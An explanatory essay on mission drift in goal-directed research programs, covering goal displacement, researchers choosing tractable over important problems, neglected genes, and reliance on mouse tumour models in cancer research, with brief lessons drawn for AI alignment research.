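# Mission Drift in Goal-Directed Research Programs and Its Lessons for AI Alignment

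## What mission-oriented research is and how it can drift

Mission-oriented research is research that a government or another funder pays for to reach a stated practical goal, rather than to gain knowledge for its own sake. Such goals have included curing cancer, producing electricity from nuclear fusion and landing people on the Moon. Mission drift occurs when a program's work stops serving its stated goal although nobody with authority over the program has openly decided to change that goal. Drift is hard to see from outside, and sometimes from inside, because the laboratories stay busy and keep publishing papers. Much of the difficulty in judging a research program is telling drift from reorientation, which is an openly argued and authorised change of goal or route.

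The phrase "mission-oriented" comes from the military and space sectors, and economists have used it since at least the late 1960s. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines mission-oriented innovation policy as a co-ordinated package of measures that addresses well-defined objectives within a defined time frame. The package may extend beyond research to regulation and the marketing of finished products, but the definition's two central elements, a definite objective and a time frame, also apply to research. Many programs that claim the name lack them. The OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* counts 241 active missions as of September 2025 and warns of "mission-washing", which means applying the word to projects that have little to do with the approach. A program that adopted the word but never had a definite objective cannot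 drift in the strict sense.

Apollo, the American program that landed people on the Moon, is the standard example of mission-oriented research. In *Public R&D and social challenges*, Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) explain that it was so clear a case because the federal government supplied all of the research money, the agency that paid for the technology also used it, and the program ended once it reached its technological objective. They say the same of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They think both are poor models for a problem such as climate change, where private firms and other parties decide whether to adopt a new technology and powerful interests support the old ones.

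In investigator-led research, the scientist chooses the question. A biologist seeking funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, typically writes a proposal for one project. Scientists outside the government compare it with rival proposals, and their judgement largely determines which are funded. Congress sets the agency's budget, but no official orders a particular result by a particular date.

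Laird (2020), in *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems*, traces this arrangement to a political fight of the 1940s. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted an agency that would direct research to national needs and give a range of groups a say in choosing projects. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, wanted generous public funding controlled by scientists. Bush's side argued that nobody can foresee which basic findings will lead to useful technology, so the government should pay for the best science and let the applications follow. Laird writes that Bush knew this account was too simple, but it worked politically. Yet the European Commission (2024) lists Bush's own wartime office, whose spending rose from $6.4 million in fiscal 1941 to $145.5 million in fiscal 1944, among its archetypes of a mission. Congress ended up with a hybrid in which the NIH and the new National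 Science Foundation mostly followed Bush, while other agencies kept the older mission-oriented methods.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, since the NIH has a health mission too. Sampat (2012), in *Mission-oriented biomedical research at the NIH*, documents a lasting tension between the agency's health and science missions, along with "safety valve" mechanisms that let it occasionally target particular diseases. The worry is that scientists compete for priority and prestige, and LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) points out that those rewards may not lead them to want what society wants. Thakur (2025), in *Increasing the Value of Federal Investigator-Initiated Research through Agency Impact Goals*, proposes keeping investigator-led grants and setting a health goal for each NIH institute. So the public expects a benefit from both kinds of funding. Apollo differs from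 a project grant in who picks the question and whether anyone has said in advance what would count as finishing.

### The chain from mission to measure

The Moon landing was a goal that teams could work on directly. Most missions are more distant from the research, so a funder has to break them down in steps. The funder first derives from the mission an intermediate goal that research could plausibly deliver. A program brings together money and people to pursue that goal, and is divided into projects that are each small enough for one team. The team and the funder judge each project by its own measure of success.

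Suppose a government wants to end hunger in a dry province. Larger grain harvests would help, so officials make them the intermediate goal and set up a program to breed drought-tolerant wheat. One project tests a promising variety at the research station, measuring success in tonnes per hectare, and the variety yields a third more than the old one. Each step in the reasoning is sound. Larger harvests do relieve hunger, drought-tolerant wheat does give larger harvests, this variety does tolerate drought, and tonnes per hectare is a fair measure of that. But the hungry households own little land and cannot afford the seed. Bigger farms sow it and sell the surplus outside the province, so hunger does not fall.

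Everyone in this story was right about their own link, but success at one level brings success at the next only under certain conditions. Larger harvests relieve hunger if the hungry grow the grain or can buy it. Good results at the research station carry over if poor farmers can get the seed. Because these conditions concern the connection between levels, a plant breeder responsible for tonnes per hectare has no particular reason to check them, and a program can run for years without it being anyone's job to do so.

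The OECD reports a similar pattern in real programs. Most of the net-zero missions it studied produced many of their expected effects and improved on earlier policies, but their achievements so far fall short of what countries need to meet their national targets. Most of these missions are only a few years old, so this is weak evidence of failure. One remedy, which the OECD lists among the benefits to aim for, is to define targets as impacts and not only as research results. This brings the measure closer to the mission, but impacts show only in the medium to long run. A funder who wants to know this year whether the money is well spent has to rely on earlier measures, such as research results, which are only loosely connected to the mission.

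### Goal displacement

People who work at one link can come to care about it more than about the end it was supposed to serve. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of how this happens in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, which he reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A large organisation needs its officials to behave reliably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them for it with secure posts and promotion by seniority. To be on the safe side, it instils more devotion to the rules than the work requires. Officials then come to value the rules for their own sake rather than as a means to the organisation's aims. They apply the rules even in cases that the people who drew them up did not foresee, and there the habits that usually make the organisation efficient cause it to fail.

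Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, and the law required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau held that his time in Antarctica had broken his residence, although he had gone on an American ship as a member of an American expedition. Officials could not treat the expedition's base as American soil.

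Merton grants that officials defend their advantages, but he thinks it is perhaps more important that they take pride in their craft and resist changes that others impose on it. Laziness and corruption play no part in his account. He also borrows the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea of "trained incapacity", in which skills that once served people well become blind spots when conditions change.

Merton argued from a handful of examples and did not count how often displacement happens. Scientists also have no rule book like an official's, though he noticed that they were becoming employees of large organisations, since a physicist does not own his cyclotron. Laird's history offers a closer parallel in research. The number of American universities that offered doctorates grew from 89 in 1945 to 425 in 2003, and more and more of them made winning grants a condition of hiring and promotion. Grants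 are a means of doing research, but once a career depends on them, a scientist has reason to propose whatever reviewers will fund, whether or not it does much for the agency's mission. The pressure on scientists comes from competition, whereas Merton's officials had security, but in both cases the means displaces the end.

### Drift as outsiders see it

Merton looked at organisations from within, whereas the management scholars Grimes, Williams and Zhao begin with how outsiders see them. Their paper *Anchors Aweigh* (2019) defines mission drift as a perceived discontinuity between an organisation's actions and its image, meaning what outsiders take to be central and distinctive about it. Their *Beyond hybridity* (2020) replaces "image" with "identity", but still treats drift as something people perceive.

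In their model, an organisation answers to groups whose values differ and keep changing, and this pressure leads it to act in ways that break with its past. The form of the break depends on how closely leaders attend to the competing demands and how much freedom they have over money. If leaders attend closely, the change tends to be co-ordinated; if they do not, members improvise separately. Leaders with very little financial freedom tend to follow whoever controls the funds, while those with plenty indulge pet projects. In both situations, the change may reach the core of what the organisation does. Outsiders then judge whether the organisation is still authentic and whether it is responding sensibly to its circumstances. Finally, the organisation tries to close the gap with its past by changing either what it does or how it explains itself.

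Grimes and colleagues do not think drift is always bad. Some of it is adaptation, and an organisation that never changed might not survive. Their main example of a complaint about drift comes from Muhammad Yunus, the pioneer of small loans to the poor, who accused several microfinance lenders of shifting their focus from the poor to profit.

Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, reply that this theory rests on a "shaky foundation" because it assumes that an organisation has a single mission that everyone understands. They argue that almost all organisations have several objectives. Some pursue them in separate units, where the same change can look faithful to one audience and like drift to another. Others try to merge them, which makes it unclear what the change should be compared with. A nanotechnology start-up that spends more on basic science, for example, could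 be drifting away from commerce or investing in future products. The model treats the presence of groups with different values as a cause of drift, but the three critics suggest that in an organisation with several goals, these groups may be what stops any one goal from crowding out the rest. They also object that the model does not clearly separate drift from deliberate strategic change, whereas earlier writers had treated drift as slow, unintended and often visible only in retrospect. Grimes and colleagues answered that their first article had already dealt with the main objection.

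The critics are right about research agencies. Most biomedical scientists see a grant for basic cell biology as part of the NIH's job, but a patients' group that wants a treatment sees it as a distraction. Foray and colleagues, summarising a study by Laura Anadon, note that the United States has given each of its energy research programs several goals. By the OECD's count, 70% of missions to cut carbon emissions also had explicit economic aims, such as creating jobs. Anyone who claims that a program has drifted therefore has to say which stated goal its work has stopped serving. That is often possible, because a program is narrower than an agency and someone had to write down its purpose to get funding.

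The emphasis on perception is harder to accept for research. Outsiders can see that a bank has begun to lend to richer customers, but few can see that a line of experiments no longer bears on a disease. If drift is defined by perception, a program could abandon its goal for a decade and count as faithful until somebody noticed, even though its work had stopped serving that goal.

Varendh-Mansson and colleagues cite findings that audiences punish intentional departures from expected behaviour more harshly than unintentional ones. If research funders react the same way, a manager who doubts a program's goal has a reason to let the program drift quietly rather than argue openly for changing the goal. Neither article in the exchange tests this on research programs, and the evidence comes from other kinds of organisation.

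### Four routes, and a shortage of money

Four kinds of drift recur in research programs. In tractability substitution, researchers may replace the problem that matters with a related one that they can solve or publish sooner. They may also guide their work by a proxy, an easily observed measure that stands in for the goal, such as tumour shrinkage in mice for patient survival, and keep using it after it has stopped tracking the goal. A program may acquire a constituency of people, firms and districts whose income or standing depends on it, and who will defend it whether or not it still serves its purpose. Finally, scientists and officials may win funding by promising dates and results that the work cannot deliver, and then have to manage the program around those promises.

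Fusion power has a different problem, because its goal has stayed the same but its funding no longer matches that goal. Researchers can remain fully committed to the goal and still have no affordable way to reach it. Citing Anadon's study, Foray and colleagues say that unstable goals and funding have been a crucial weakness of American energy research in general. They add that this instability also discourages the private investment on which new energy technology depends.

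These cases are useful to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, because their goal is distant and they have no quick test of progress towards it. A cancer drug must eventually keep patients alive in a trial, but an alignment method can pass every test researchers know how to run on present systems without showing that it will work on later, more capable ones. In the meantime, researchers have to rely on nearer measures, much as the plant breeder relies on tonnes per hectare. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) already alleges that the field has drifted towards easy problems, and *What just happened?* alleges that it has drifted towards making AI systems more capable. *A rocket interpretability analogy* compares the study of AI models' inner workings with the rocketry of the Apollo years.

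## Choosing problems that can be solved over problems that matter

Tractability substitution, or replacing a hard problem with an easier one, often begins with a deadline. A biologist on a three-year grant needs results before she applies for the next one. She picks whichever question related to her funder's goal is most likely to give her a publishable answer in time. Her results help her win more funding, and some years later the agency asks her to review other people's proposals. She looks for what worked in her own career: a clear question, a proven method and promising early data. Proposals on harder problems tend to lack these, so she marks them down, and younger colleagues learn which proposals get approved.

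Nobody in this sequence decides to abandon the goal. The biologist may believe throughout that she is serving it, and in a sense she is, because her question is relevant to it. The harm depends on how much less her question matters than the one she passed over.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two hypothetical projects. Project A has a 10% chance of producing a result worth 100 units to the mission, and project B has an 80% chance of producing a result worth 2. The expected value is 10 for A and 1.6 for B, so A is about six times better for the mission. But if the researcher's pay and next grant depend on how many results she produces, regardless of their worth, she picks B, because it yields an average of 0.8 results per grant and A yields 0.1.

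A funder could pay more for success on A. If success on B earns the researcher 1 and success on A earns her *r*, she prefers A when 0.1 × *r* is greater than 0.8, so *r* must exceed 8, a premium of more than 7 over the payment for B. In general, the pay for A divided by the pay for B must exceed B's chance of success divided by A's. If B's chance stays at 80%, the figures change with A's chance as follows.

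| Chance that A succeeds | A's expected value to the mission | Pay for a success on A must exceed (B = 1) | Better project for the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 4 | A |
| 10% | 10 | 8 | A |
| 5% | 5 | 16 | A |
| 2% | 2 | 40 | A |
| 1% | 1 | 80 | B |

The last row matters too, because once A's chance falls below 1.6%, B is the better project even for a funder who cares only about the mission, and a researcher who chooses it is not drifting. At exactly 1.6%, the required pay for A is 50 times B's, and A's result is also worth 50 times as much. A funder who paid for each result in proportion to its worth would therefore always lead this researcher to the right project. In practice, a result's worth usually becomes clear too late for a funder to base pay on it, and nobody knows the chances in advance.

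The calculation also ignores the consequences of failure for her. Suppose she loses her job if a grant produces no results, and she values the job at five times the pay for a success on B. The required pay for a success on A then rises from 8 to 43. If she values the job at more than six times the pay for a success on B, she will still choose B even when pay is fully proportional to worth. The funder can reduce its own risk by spreading its money. Ten independent projects like A give it a 65% chance of at least one success, though on average nine in ten of the researchers will still fail.

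Survey evidence fits this account. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked a nationally representative sample of American academics how hypothetical grants with randomly varied features would change their research. Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among tenured professors, whose jobs were already safe. Longer and larger grants also made participants less concerned with speed. Because the grants were hypothetical, the answers show only how researchers expect to behave.

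The reviewing stage strengthens the effect even if nobody changes their opinion. Suppose 100 researchers work on projects like A and 100 on projects like B, and after one grant 10 of the A researchers and 80 of the B researchers have a result. If the agency invites only people with results to review, 80 of its 90 reviewers have built their careers on projects like B. If the researchers without results leave the field and the others choose the same kind of project again, the next round leaves 1 A researcher and 64 B researchers.

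### Searching where the light is

The streetlight effect is researchers' tendency to study what is easy to study. The New Republic defines it with a joke about a man who looks for his lost wallet under a streetlight, instead of where he thinks he dropped it, because the light is better there. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has applied the idea to his own field. The effect is closely related to tractability substitution. In the streetlight effect, existing data and tools determine where people search, whether or not the answer is likely to be there.

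*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which perfectly rational researchers choose problems that can be solved over problems that matter, so laziness need not be the cause. Several researchers choose among projects of unknown value in two rounds. After the first round, everyone learns what the chosen projects were worth, and in the second anyone may switch to the best one. Researchers who pick the same project do not have to share its value.

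One of their numerical examples has five researchers and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. If nobody knows any project's value at the start, each researcher tries a different one. They get 3.6 each on average in the first round, then all move to the best project found, which is worth about 11 on average. Each researcher therefore gets 14.6 on average over the two rounds, and there is a 67% chance that somebody finds a project worth 15.

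Now suppose everyone is told beforehand that a particular project is worth 6. A researcher who explores elsewhere gives up 2.4 on average in the first round for a 20% chance of gaining 9 in the second, which is worth 1.8. So everyone stays with the known project, gets 12 over the two rounds, and never finds anything worth 15. The information was accurate, but it left all of them worse off, because whoever explores bears the expected loss alone while everyone benefits from what she learns. Learning that a project was worth 0 would have done far less damage, since people would avoid it.

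The effect occurs only when the best projects are neither too common nor too rare. If they are common enough, people look for them anyway, and if they are rare enough, looking for them isn't worthwhile even for the group.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested whether people behave like this in an online experiment with 180 participants in December 2024. Groups of five chose among five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, over two periods like those in the model. The players knew that 60% of the gems were topazes, 20% rubies and 20% diamonds, with diamonds worth the most. In some rounds, the experimenters showed everyone the gem under one mountain before play began. When it was a ruby, the share of hidden mountains that players explored fell by 38.6 percentage points compared with rounds that gave no information, and groups were 56% less likely to find a diamond in rounds that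 contained one. Showing a topaz made no significant difference.

Total earnings fell by only about 5% when the players saw a ruby, because a ruby still paid more than half as much as a diamond. In a mission where the best result is worth fifty times the ordinary one, missing it would be a much larger loss, though people might also search harder for it, according to the model.

The same paper applies the model to the search for genes that cause human diseases. In 1982 scientists found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare condition marked by extremely low HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Scientists focused on that gene and did not identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, found only weak candidates. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, although the two diseases had received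 a similar number of publications.

To check whether this pair was typical, Hoelzemann and colleagues used a database of published links between genes and diseases from 1980 to 2019. (They give the number of diseases as 3,864 in one place and 5,519 in another.) They compared diseases that had a middling candidate gene by 2000 with diseases that had only weak ones. Diseases in the first group were 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough and waited 1.7 years longer for one. The paper's headline figures are larger, at 16 points and 2.8 years. After scientists discovered a middling gene, the number of new genes they explored each year fell by 24% relative to the average.

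Early candidate genes do not turn up at random, so diseases with a middling one might differ from others in other ways. The study addresses this problem by using the genes that humans share with mice. Scientists tend to study these genes first because experiments on mice are cheaper, and diseases differ in how many of the shared genes happen to be middling. Breakthroughs were rarer and slower for diseases with more middling shared genes.

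Hoelzemann and colleagues still found the delay when they looked only at diseases with a known breakthrough by 2019, which addresses the objection that some diseases have no strong gene to find. In that group they found less exploration in the years just after the middling discovery but no difference over the whole period. Their measure also has a weakness, because the database scores a gene partly by how many sources support its link to the disease. A high score therefore reflects how much scientists have studied the link as well as how much the gene matters.

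Competition reduced the effect. In the experiment, the effect weakened when only three players could profit from the same mountain and vanished when only one could. Among diseases, it was strong in the quarter with the fewest scientists, where a middling early find cut the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points, and absent in the quarter with the most. These results can be reconciled with the common complaint that competition makes scientists timid, because there are two kinds of competition. Competition for credit on one finding drives latecomers to look elsewhere, whereas competition for grants, where any publishable result counts, pushes people towards project B. Science may have too little of the first kind to offset the second, since by an estimate that Hoelzemann and colleagues cite, a follow-up project earns about 79% as many citations as the first project.

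### The genes biologists keep studying

Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, and biologists concentrate on a minority of them. To find out why, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) combined 36 sources of data in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*. They used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene to train a statistical model to predict how many papers had been published about it. They measured the accuracy of the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means the model ranks the genes perfectly and 0 means it does no better than chance.

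The model scored 0.64 with all the features and 0.61 with only 15 of them. These included the gene's length, how much RNA and protein cells make from it, and the protein's electrical charge. Scientists already suspected that such features made genes easier or harder to study with traditional methods. When the team added the number of papers on the gene's counterparts in other species, the score rose to 0.87.

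The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The features, together with the dates of the first reports on counterpart genes, also predicted NIH spending on each gene, with a score of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features describing known links between genes and diseases raised the score only to 0.73, and the disease links alone scored 0.43. Ease of study therefore predicted NIH spending better than known medical relevance did, even though the agency's mission is health.

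Biologists are not necessarily studying the wrong genes. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of medical importance, such as turning up in genetic surveys of human traits. But they received thirteen times the attention. Whether that is too much depends on how quickly the returns to further work on a gene decline, which the study did not measure. The NIH also never promised to study every gene. The finding shows that how easy genes are to study influences the direction of a whole field, but it does not show that a particular program abandoned its goal.

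The later paper *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* suggests that the neglected genes often appear as hits in experiments that test thousands of genes at once, but that scientists drop them when they summarise and write up the results. According to *Improving Reproducibility and Candidate Selection in Transcriptomics Using Meta-analysis*, researchers prefer well-studied genes because following up one candidate can take years and a wrong choice can damage the career of the person doing the work. Stoeger and colleagues also warn that work on little-known genes could put junior scientists' careers at greater risk.

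Grants for exploration, the obvious remedy, have not corrected the imbalance at the NIH. Its exploratory grants that do not require preliminary data closely reproduced the same pattern, as did its grants for innovative research, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the publications. Waiving that requirement evidently did not change what applicants proposed or what reviewers liked.

### What it costs to change direction

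A funder can also name the neglected topic and offer money for it. The NIH does this through targeted calls, each setting aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject. One reason for these calls, according to Thomas Insel when he was director of the National Institute of Mental Health, is that high-risk science "may suffer in peer review" when scientists submit it unprompted. Other NIH staff described using them to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants. So officials believed that ordinary review left some work out, although their testimony does not prove that reviewers favour the kind of problem that established their own reputations.

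In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers, who also co-wrote the grant survey, used these calls to estimate how much expected funding a scientist would want in exchange for moving a given distance from past work. He based the estimate on how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched a call, how much money the call offered and who applied.

Getting scientists to change their research by one standard deviation, a small shift by the standards of normal scientific careers, required a fourfold increase in expected funds. The abstract of Myers's working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. To illustrate these distances, Myers imagined a team that had just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. His examples of its next project, which span two standard deviations but all stay within virology,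 are a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a DNA vaccine against the monkey counterpart of HIV, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

He also estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million before making a 30% change, more than any common NIH grant pays. Similarity to past work mattered far more than money in the decision to apply. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

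The calls did influence the scientists who won them. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and their papers moved closer to the call's subject, but both effects faded after four to five years. Scientists are reluctant to change subject partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost over $100,000 and training takes years. Myers knew of no grant whose sole purpose was to let a scientist change subject.

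Myers found that scientists stay near their old problems, not that they prefer easy ones. The two tendencies reinforce each other, because once a field starts on tractable problems, moving it to others is expensive. But he also found that the more productive scientists went after targeted grants, and he thinks this may more than make up for the extra cost. Even if redirection is expensive, it is worth funding when the neglected problem is valuable enough, as project A is.

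### When the easier problem is the right one

Defenders of tractable work argue that it builds the tools and knowledge needed for hard problems, and that a problem too hard today may be manageable in ten years. Stoeger and colleagues' data partly support them. Papers that reported new human genes were unusually likely to cite work on other species, including mice, fruit flies and yeast. When the team added to its model the dates when scientists first reported on a gene's counterparts in other species, its prediction of when they first reported on the human gene improved from 0.48 to 0.71. Research on yeast, chosen because it is easy to study, seems to have led to work on human genes. Hoelzemann and colleagues also favour tools that cover a whole field evenly, such as the Human Genome Project, because these do not draw everyone to one middling option.

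In the invented example, this defence works only if solving B greatly improves someone else's chance of solving A. Suppose a second team will attempt A after our researcher finishes. If she also attempts A, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 19%, which is worth 19 to the mission. If she takes B instead, her choice matches that value only if solving B raises the second team's chance on A from 10% to a little over 19%. A tool that nearly doubles the chance of solving a hard problem is a real achievement, though some tools do more. But if no second team attempts A, B is worth 1.6 regardless of what it might have made possible.

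One way to tell tool-building from drift is to check whether success on the easier problem improves the odds of solving the harder one. Hoelzemann and colleagues ran a test of this kind, asking whether a middling gene for one disease tended to be a breakthrough gene for a related disease. Middling genes were only slightly more likely than weak ones to be breakthroughs for the related disease, and they were usually middling there too. This made it hard to justify continued work on such genes by its possible benefits for related diseases.

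The other question is whether anyone goes back to the harder problem once the tools exist. The record on genes is discouraging. Many unstudied genes share the features that make well-known genes easy to work on, and large-scale experiments keep finding them, yet the inequality in attention has stayed constant since 2000. Stoeger and colleagues estimated that at the current pace, scientists would need at least five decades to study every gene adequately. Myers's figures suggest that waiting may not be enough, because by then the people who built the tools will have spent years specializing in something else. A program that defends its tractable work as preparation can make that claim testable by naming the hard problem, the date by which the tools should be ready and the team that will then have money to use them.

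## How mouse tumours became the measure of progress against cancer

Drift is easier to judge in American cancer research than in the neglect of some genes, because Congress stated the research's purpose in 1971 and the government counts cancer deaths each year.

### What Congress asked for

In April 1970 the Senate authorised a panel of consultants on "the conquest of cancer", which reported that December. According to the chronology in *Cancer Crusade*, a history of the law that followed, President Richard Nixon called for an extra $100 million for cancer research in his State of the Union message of 22 January 1971. Three days later Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits introduced a Conquest of Cancer Act. Nixon signed a later bill, the National Cancer Act of 1971, on 23 December.

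Congress authorised $400 million for the first year of the National Cancer Institute's new program, $500 million for the second and $600 million for the third. It authorised another $90 million over the three years for work with state health agencies on diagnosis, prevention and treatment. The director of the institute, which is the part of the NIH that pays for cancer research, could set up fifteen new clinical research centres. He would also send his budget straight to the President, and the head of the NIH and the health secretary could comment on it but not change it. A three-person panel would meet at least twelve times a year and tell the President at once about anything that delayed the program.

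These are the powers of someone running a mission. But the OECD defines a mission by an objective that can be completed and a date for completing it, and Congress set neither. Dates came later, with the institute's 2015 target and the cancer "moonshots". The Act does not contain the word "cure". Its declared purpose was to enlarge the powers of the institute and the NIH "in order to advance the national effort against cancer". Congress hoped this would sooner give doctors better ways to prevent and treat the disease.

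The Act's backers wanted different things from it. Nixon's speech had proposed a campaign to find a cure, but Benno Schmidt, the first chairman of the three-member President's Cancer Panel, said they were not looking for a magic bullet. He described the aim as giving the best scientists their chance and shortening the wait before patients benefited, in a statement the panel still displays.

The sharpest disagreement was over who would direct the work. The journalist Leaf (2004), in *Why We’re Losing The War On Cancer (And How to Win it)*, describes how Sidney Farber, the Boston physician who pioneered chemotherapy, argued for a single coordinated assault. Farber told Congress that the 325,000 patients who would die that year could not wait for scientists to understand cancer fully, and that doctors had used vaccination and aspirin long before anyone knew how they worked. The medical societies,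 the medical schools and the three biggest cancer hospitals wanted federal money with very little federal direction. Farber lost, and Congress told the director to have grants reviewed, as far as possible, by panels made up mainly of scientists from outside the government. Much as in the compromise of the 1940s, the director controlled the plan and the budget, while scientists largely controlled which projects got the money.

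### How the mouse came to stand for the patient

The surest way to find out whether a chemical helps cancer patients is to give it to some of them and see who lives longer. Nobody can do that with thousands of untested chemicals, some of them poisonous, so the National Cancer Institute began screening them on mice in the 1950s, well before the Act. Technicians injected mice with leukaemia cells, treated some of the animals and counted how many extra days they lived. In the 1970s the institute added human tumours grafted into mice, called xenografts.

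Robert Weinberg, a biologist at MIT who discovered one of the first human cancer genes, described the graft method to Leaf. Researchers grow human cancer cells in a dish and inject them into a mouse whose immune system is too weak to reject them. Once a tumour forms, they give the mouse a drug and watch how the tumour responds. Vishva Dixit, then a research executive at the drug company Genentech, estimated that 99% of investigators used such grafts. He thought they did so because it was convenient, since a researcher can judge a tumour's size just by looking at it.

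The grafts moved the measure further from the goal. The leukaemia test at least recorded how long the animal lived, whereas a shrinking graft shows only that the drug affected a lump of cells. Still, the choice was sensible at first. Bruce Chabner, who ran the institute's cancer-treatment division for many years, pointed out that a compound that cures high blood pressure in a mouse will probably work in people, and in the 1950s there was no obvious reason to expect cancer to be so different.

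Scientists' careers came to depend on the measure too. Jean-Pierre Issa, a leukaemia researcher at the M.D. Anderson cancer centre in Houston, described to Leaf how a scientist alters one gene slightly, sees a drastic effect on cancer in mice, publishes in a leading journal, and then uses that paper to win grants. Leaf searched the PubMed database and counted 150,855 published experiments on mice by cancer researchers. He wrote that very few of them had led to a treatment.

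In *Mouse Models*, the oncologist Raza (2014) writes that many eminent scientists have spent their lives on mouse cancers and review one another's grants. She decided in the early 1980s to work mainly on fresh cells from patients with a bone marrow disease, and over three decades she collected more than 50,000 marrow biopsies and other samples. When she found a pattern of gene activity that predicted how patients would respond to treatment, she applied to the NIH for money to confirm it. The reviewers' main criticism was that she should first reproduce the result in mice. This is one applicant's account of one rejection, but it fits the tendency of reviewers to reward approaches that worked for them.

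Weinberg gave two further reasons why the method survived. Nobody had a better animal to replace the mouse, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, still treated the grafts as the gold standard for predicting whether a drug would be useful, so companies seeking approval had good reason to submit graft results.

A similar substitution happened in patient trials, where doctors often judge a drug by whether it shrinks tumours. Regulators in the United States and Europe have accepted tumour shrinkage as grounds for faster approval since the mid-1990s, although it does not reliably predict whether patients do better, according to *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care*. In 2003 the FDA approved the lung cancer drug Iressa because it had shrunk tumours in 10% of the patients studied, though no controlled trial had yet shown that it prolonged life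 or relieved symptoms.

Shrinking a tumour can achieve little. By the time a doctor finds a solid tumour, it typically contains more than a billion cells. If a drug killed 90% of a billion cells, the result would look spectacular on a scan, but the remaining hundred million would need to double only three or four times to restore the tumour to its old size. Some cells may also have already spread to the liver or the brain, and this spread, called metastasis, causes about 90% of cancer deaths.

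### Why the models predict poorly

A grafted tumour differs from a patient's cancer in several ways, most of which make a drug look better than it is. The grafted cells have usually been grown in a dish before they enter the mouse. Cells in a patient's tumour keep mutating as they divide, so the tumour becomes a mixture of slightly different cancers, some of which may resist a drug that kills the rest. Chabner told Leaf that the tumours researchers produce quickly in mice cannot imitate this. He said a scientist who changes one gene in a mouse may claim to have a model of lung cancer, but lung cancer in people has a hundred mutations.

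The weak immune system that lets the graft grow also makes the test badly suited to drugs that activate the patient's own immune cells, a class of treatment that later proved important. The mice have little immune response to activate, so a good drug can look useless.

In *When is a Negative a Positive?*, published in The Translational Scientist, the Canadian cancer biologist Robert Kerbel lists other faults in mouse experiments. Most use mice two to four months old, the equivalent of children, whose bodies handle drugs quite differently from those of elderly patients. Most treat a single tumour where it first grew, whereas most clinical trials enrol people whose cancer has already spread. And most use groups of six to ten animals or fewer, which makes a false positive likely. Kerbel would rather use twelve to fifteen older mice per group, let the cancer spread before treating it, and measure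 how long the animals live. He admits that such experiments would cost far more and usually produce disappointing results, which journals are reluctant to publish, so a graduate student who ran one could end up without a paper.

Drugs that looked good in mice have mostly failed in people. About a decade ago, *Preclinical mouse cancer models*, a primer in the journal Cell, reported that only about 5% of new cancer drugs win approval and that most of the others fail because they don't work well enough. Kerbel cites a 2012 article reporting that more than 60% of large final-stage cancer trials are negative. These trials usually cost over $100 million each.

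The failure rate in trials does not prove Raza's conclusion that mouse models are "essentially worthless for drug development". Suppose a company has 10,000 compounds, of which 100 would help patients. Its mouse test passes half of the useful ones and a tenth of the useless ones. That sends 50 useful and 990 useless compounds into trials, and 4.8% of them succeed. Picking compounds at random would give a success rate of 1%, so the mouse test makes each trial almost five times as likely to succeed, even though about 95% still fail. The test also rejects 50 drugs that would have worked.

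To find out how well mouse tests predict a drug's value to patients, researchers would have to compare drugs that did well in mice with drugs that did badly and see which helped more patients. Companies rarely give people a drug that failed in mice, so this comparison is almost never possible. Roy Herbst, who ran large lung cancer trials at M.D. Anderson, told Leaf that the field had probably lost many useful drugs this way. The strongest complaint against mouse models is therefore that nobody measured how well they predicted results in patients, although so much money depended on the answer. Weinberg said in 2004 that scientists had known for more than a decade, perhaps two, that many of these models had very little predictive power.

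### A remark about curing mice

The best-known admission came from Richard Klausner, director of the National Cancer Institute. On 6 May 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Cancer Drugs Face Long Road From Mice to Men* (1998) quoted him as saying that the history of cancer research had been a history of curing cancer in the mouse. "We have cured mice of cancer for decades," he said, "and it simply didn't work in humans." This appears to be the remark's first publication. Time's *The Hope the Hype* repeated it soon afterwards, crediting the Los Angeles Times but changing "humans" to "people".

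Klausner was trying to calm public excitement over a front-page story the New York Times had run the previous Sunday. It described angiostatin and endostatin, two proteins that made tumours vanish in mice by cutting off the tumours' blood supply. Patients all over the country were asking their doctors for the proteins, but no company had yet managed to make the human versions for a trial. Klausner was warning patients about these two proteins, not reviewing his institute's methods.

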